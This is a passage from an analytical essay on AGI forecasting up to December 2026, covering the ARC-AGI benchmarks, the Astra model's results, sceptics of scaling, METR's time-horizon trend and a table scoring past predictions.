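ARC Prize now describes what is missing in similar terms. By Faisal's account, its team said in December that leading models could exhaustively work through open problems once somebody had formalised them, and gave the Riemann proof as an example. To formalise a problem is to state exactly what would count as a solution. Riemann had done that 167 years earlier. On this view, models still don't come up with the problem, or with the new concept that makes a problem worth stating. Mike Knoop considers this the major remaining gap, according to Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*

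The rejected papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues fit the claim well. Epoch's test fits it less well, because the models had an exact score to improve and failed anyway. Formalising a problem may not be enough if every attempt takes hours of computing and chance affects the result.

The mathematics is also hard to classify. Mathematicians often solve old problems by inventing new concepts, so solving a problem that somebody else stated can still require invention. It is hard to judge whether Claude's proof contains such a concept while nobody can read it. The August result came from a request to prove something else, and Anthropic reports that Claude volunteered to write it up as a paper. That is a small step towards choosing its own problems, though Sumner was guiding the work.

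Bauschard describes a more demanding test proposed by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. It would be a clean test of invention but hard to run, because far less text survives from before 1910 than a modern model needs.

Faisal reports that the ARC Prize Foundation aims to release its own test, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones. In September the foundation said it was exploring how to evaluate "open-ended innovation" and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.

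Such a test is hard to design because a benchmark needs a rule for scoring answers, and writing an exact rule already formalises much of the problem. Epoch avoided this by hiding an invention that people had already made, but newer models had learned about SDPO before Epoch finished its study. Expert graders, as in the shadow evaluations, can recognise an idea that nobody anticipated, but they are slow and may disagree.

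### A prediction or a moved target

The sceptics have arguably raised their standard for AGI. In 2024 Chollet said that if a language model reached 80 percent on the first ARC benchmark, AGI would "quite possibly" be on track. Language models have since nearly saturated that benchmark and two harder ones. ARC Prize also wrongly expected that people would continue to need fewer moves than the models.

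The new standard is also higher. Ordinary people could solve the earlier puzzles and games, but very few people ever invent a scientific concept. A system could therefore fail a test of invention and still match most people.

In the sceptics' defence, ARC Prize said in March, when the leading models scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3, that saturating the test would not prove AGI. Ndea had also made invention its aim before Astra came out. Invention falls under the foundation's definition because some humans have that skill. A series of tests designed around the remaining gap also has to change when the gap changes.

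This answers the charge that the sceptics raised invention only after being proved wrong about games. But their claim isn't yet a precise prediction, because it doesn't specify what kind of system will fail or for how long. Chollet's view implies that larger models of the present kind will keep scoring very low on ARC-AGI-4 until somebody adds a new method. If they reach high scores within six months through more training and better memory, as they did on ARC-AGI-3, that will be strong evidence against his view.

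## 2024 to 2026: how forecasts moved

Chollet has moved his forecast date for AGI earlier as language models have improved. Some forecasters who expected current methods to reach AGI very soon now think it will take longer.

### Chollet's dates

In 2024 Chollet thought AGI was about ten years away, or roughly 2034. In 2025 he cut this to about five years, or 2030. The biggest surprise between the two forecasts was o3. When he announced its score, he wrote that it could adapt to new tasks as no GPT model had, and that "all intuition about AI capabilities" needed updating (quoted in Willison, 2024). But Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, still held that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization".

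In March 2026 he expected AGI in the early 2030s, a forecast that had hardly moved in a year. According to Summify's summary of an interview, he predicted AGI by 2030, at about the time of ARC-AGI-6 or ARC-AGI-7. ARC-AGI-3 came out in 2026 and ARC-AGI-4 is due in early 2027, so at one benchmark a year, ARC-AGI-6 and ARC-AGI-7 would appear in 2029 and 2030.

According to the same summary, the AGI he has in mind might be fewer than 10,000 lines of code working on a base of knowledge, and would not be a larger language model. He attributes the success of coding agents to exact feedback, such as tests that a program passes or fails, and to their ability to model how code runs. He thinks neither requires the agents to be better at handling new problems.

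Then Astra nearly saturated ARC-AGI-3. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), citing The Decoder, reports that Chollet moved his AGI forecast earlier again, but it doesn't give the new year. According to quotes in a forum thread started by intenex, the speed surprised him. He had expected a leading model to need about a year to saturate the benchmark, depending on how directly companies targeted it, and it took about half that time.

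Beating a benchmark six months early is not by itself a reason to expect AGI sooner. Chollet had told Fast Company, as quoted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, that companies raised their ARC-AGI-2 scores by "preemptive brute forcing", or trying to guess every possible task in advance. He expected them to do the same on ARC-AGI-3, though it would be harder and more expensive. If he thought this fully explained Astra's score, he would have had little reason to change his AGI date. The change suggests he thinks the model actually got better at learning unfamiliar games.

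Astra's results on other measures were less surprising. Pixel Magazine notes that it scored 169 on Epoch AI's combined index, a clear record, but only 61 on the index from Artificial Analysis, another testing firm, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Latent Space's roundup of reactions to OpenAI's launch says that Epoch's previous record was 163 and that the new one was within the range predicted by the index's existing trend. Forecasters who relied on ARC-AGI-3 therefore had to revise their forecasts after Astra, but those who extrapolated from Epoch's index did not have to.

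### What researchers told the AAAI

The best-known survey on the question is a March 2025 survey from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In it, 76 percent of 475 AI researchers thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI (Voss 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*).

In March 2025, "current approaches" could have meant only larger pretraining runs, or also the reinforcement learning behind o3, or also agents that write and run code. A researcher who thought a language model needed a code interpreter could have answered "unlikely" because scaling the model would not be enough, or "likely" because interpreters were already in common use. The result therefore doesn't separate people who think adding tools would be enough from people who think a different kind of learning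 is needed, but it is good evidence that most of these researchers doubted the simplest version of the scaling view.

The wording of a question can also shift a forecast by decades. A late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers asked one group when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined answers gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. Another group answered the same question about every occupation instead of every task, and their combined answers gave a 50 percent chance by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the 69-year gap probably reflects the framing of the question more than any belief about AI.

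*The case for AGI by 2030* cites a 25 percent chance of the task-based milestone by 2032, and suggests that experts had not thought carefully about the difference. It also gives little weight to a 2022 forecast by superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting near-term political events, because they made it before ChatGPT came out and their predictions about computing power were badly wrong. The timing objection is fair, but it also weakens the AAAI result, which predates almost all the evidence from ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI-3 and the mathematics of 2026.

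### Four sceptics of scale

Four prominent researchers gave reasons for doubt that overlap with Chollet's, although none of them relies mainly on program synthesis.

Rich Sutton objected that language models do not learn from experience. In an interview with Patel in September 2025, he said that a model learns to predict what a person would say but does not learn, as an animal does, what happens when it acts. He argued that because the model has no goal in the world, nothing that happens next can show whether it was right. Sutton expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, and he thought this would be another case of the "bitter lesson" in his 2019 essay.

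Reinforcement learning already addresses part of this, since it gives a model a goal and a consequence by checking its answers. The remaining problem is that training normally ends before anyone uses the model. Notes and logs can partly make up for this, as when GPT-5.6 did better at NetHack with a log of its earlier attempts. But the model has to find and reread the log each time, whereas a person who has practised a skill doesn't need to look it up.

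Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar complaint to Patel in October 2025. Companies were calling 2025 the year of agents, but he expected a decade of agents. He compared an agent with an employee or an intern, and said that it could not yet remember what you told it, use a computer well or handle enough kinds of input. He did not change his forecast, but in January 2026 he wrote that within weeks he had gone from writing most of his code himself to having agents write about 80 percent of it. Computer use, which he had named as a weakness, became the main selling point of Astra.

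Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, argued in November 2025 that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that an age of research was returning. He did not believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He said the deeper problem was that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has a less promising career than one who does well after 100 hours. The comparison is close to Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence. Sutskever expected that a system that learns as well as a person would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

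Astra's results on new games are evidence against the strongest form of this argument, because the model learned those games in fewer moves than people. But the results don't show that scaling was responsible. If researchers at OpenAI found a better way to train models, the results would fit Sutskever's account of where progress has to come from.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, based his argument on the physical world. He said language models lacked even the intelligence of a cat, which can remember things, plan a series of actions and predict what will happen around it. According to JLW Newsletter's *AGI Forecasting*, he sees the flaw as architectural, so making the models larger cannot fix it. He has since left Meta to found a company that develops world models, systems that learn to predict how a situation will change.

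One of LeCun's predictions was clearly wrong. In 2022 he said that even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would not learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, but GPT-4 could answer such questions a year later. Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games also amount to small world models, though a grid game is much simpler than the kitchen or street that the cat in LeCun's comparison has to understand.

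*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* gives a broader list: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. It claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. That claim is hard to maintain after Astra, which planned long sequences of moves and learned each game in few moves. Continual learning is the hardest item to dismiss, because Sutton and Karpathy reached the same complaint from different starting points.

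### Forecasters who expect present methods to be enough

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, AI agents become good enough at programming to speed up AI research, and that research produces better agents, which speed it up further. This kind of forecast requires today's model and its tools to be good enough at improving the next model, but it doesn't require today's model to be general.

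Voss probably overstates how far Kokotajlo moved his median date for AGI in January 2026, reporting a change from 2027 to 2034. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when the scenario came out, and The Guardian's report on the revision gave 2034 as the date for superintelligence, with AI able to program on its own in the early 2030s. Still, the group had moved its dates later while Chollet was moving his earlier. One part of the scenario has begun to happen. Axios reports that other models played a significant part in supervising the training of Astra, a first for an OpenAI model.

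Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, moved in the other direction. In 2025 he was saying that AGI was five to ten years away. In October 2026 he said it could arrive by 2028 or 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026). By AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). But 24matins adds that DeepMind still has several technical limitations to solve, so his date does not imply that scale alone will be enough.

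Hassabis's date for AGI is now only a year or two before the one Chollet gave in the spring, and Chollet has since moved his forward. They still disagree about how to reach AGI, so dates alone are a poor guide to who believes in scaling.

Some AI lab leaders gave dates that have passed. In April 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human in 2025, or within two years. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months. Six months later, AI was writing far less than that across the software industry as a whole.

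### How much a score should change a forecast

*OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* calls o3's low score clear evidence that leading models were far from human-level general intelligence, but it also says that a human-level score would not be evidence of such intelligence. These claims conflict, because if failing a test makes it less likely that a system is AGI, passing must make it more likely, at least slightly.

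Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance that a new system is AGI, and that a true AGI would certainly pass the test. If only 20 percent of other systems would pass, a pass raises your estimate to

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 36 percent

If 90 percent of other systems would pass, the estimate rises only to 11 percent. The author could therefore have said, without contradiction, that passing would be weak evidence and failing would be strong evidence. ARC Prize treats its benchmarks the same way.

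Flat scores on a new test are also weak evidence for a forecast. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* observed that a chart of the GPT models' scores on ARC-AGI-2 would be mostly a flat line. The best models have since scored above 90 percent. The title's prediction may still come true, but the ARC-AGI-2 scores no longer support it.

### METR's time horizons

Many forecasts that expect AGI soon extend a trend that METR published in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR timed human experts on software and research tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI agents. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. In simplified form, METR fits the curve

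P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of one hour and b = 1, the agent succeeds at 80 percent of 15-minute tasks, 50 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks.

METR found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster from 2024. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* objects that this trend holds only for the kinds of task METR chose, and that there has been no reliable doubling on tasks that are hard for models. This objection fairly limits what the trend covers, but a steady trend in software tasks could still matter a great deal if software work is what speeds up AI research, as the AI Futures Project expects.

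The trend also measures the tools and software around the model, not just the model itself. An agent in these tests can run commands and code, and a harness controls what it remembers and when it stops. METR's earlier tests of GPT-4, which Aschenbrenner cited as evidence of "unhobbling", show how much such additions can matter. Because a curve of time horizons combines all these sources of progress, it can predict well for years without showing which source is responsible.

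This becomes a problem if one source runs out. Suppose the best agent has a time horizon of 10 hours, and the horizon doubles twice a year. A working month is about 160 hours, which is four doublings away, so the trend reaches it in two years. Now suppose that improvements to harnesses stop today, while models keep improving at the same rate:

| Doublings a year from the model | Doublings a year from the harness | Years to 160 hours if both continue | Years if harness gains stop |
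|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 8 |

The past curve is identical in all three cases, so a forecaster who has only the curve can't tell whether the answer is two years or eight. The example also assumes that the doublings from the two kinds of gain add together, but a stronger model often gets more out of the same tool.

ARC-AGI-3 shows that gains from changing a model's harness can run out. TNW stressed that letting Astra keep its reasoning brought it close to a perfect score. A developer can make that change only once, so it can't raise the score on those games any further. Harder tasks may leave room for other improvements, which models that write their own tools may keep producing.

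Forecasters can separate the sources of improvement by removing one and measuring again. OpenAI's system card for Astra includes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute of how long a task the model can do without writing out its reasoning. Astra's time horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the two models were released within months of each other. Longer written reasoning cannot explain this increase of more than three doublings. A similar series for models with and without their tools would show how much of METR's curve depends on the harness.

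### Predictions and results

On the day Astra launched, Marcus predicted many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world and the best performance in areas where a computer can verify the answer. This prediction is relevant to both sides of the debate. The table lists it with other predictions made between 2022 and 2026, and gives results as of December 2026.

| Date | Prediction | What happened | Result |
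|---|---|---|---|
| **Sceptics of scale** | | | |
| January 2022 | LeCun: a text-only model will not learn that objects move with a table | GPT-4 could answer such questions in 2023 | Miss |
| June 2024 | Chollet: a language model will probably not reach 80% on ARC-AGI-1 within a year | o3 reached 87.5% in six months, at high cost | Miss |
| December 2024 | Chollet: o3 may score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 | The released version scored about 3% | Correct |
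| October 2025 | Karpathy: useful agents will take about a decade | Agents soon wrote most of his own code | Open |
| February 2026 | Chollet: ARC-AGI-3 will last about a year | Astra nearly saturated it within six months of its release | Miss on timing |
| Before March 2026 | ARC Prize: AI will need many more moves than people | Astra needed fewer on 96% of levels | Miss |
| September 2026 | Marcus: Astra will have many problems with open-ended tasks | No model met Epoch's standard for an employee in November | Correct so far |
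| **Forecasters who expected more from present methods** | | | |
| April 2024 | Musk: AI smarter than any human in 2025, or within two years | No such system by April 2026 | Miss |
| June 2024 | Greenblatt: scale, with suitable tools and prompts, will solve ARC | Reasoning models nearly saturated ARC-AGI-1 | Correct |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner: AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible" | Training compute has grown more slowly than his best guess | Open |
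| March 2025 | Amodei: AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | Far from true across the industry by September 2025 | Miss |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo: median date for AGI of 2028 | He moved his dates back in January 2026 | Withdrawn |
| September 2026 | Brockman: "I think we're there" | Knoop replied that there was not enough evidence to call Astra AGI | Disputed |
| October 2026 | Hassabis: AGI by 2028 or 2029 | Not yet due | Open |

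The sceptics have four misses. The other side has two, plus one forecast that its author revised before it came due. These totals are weak evidence of which side forecasts better, because Chollet and ARC Prize made several short-term predictions about exact scores, which are easy to get wrong. The direction of the misses is more informative. The sceptics' four all underestimated how well models would soon do on a defined test, while the other side's two overestimated how soon models would surpass people in general or take over most of a kind of work.
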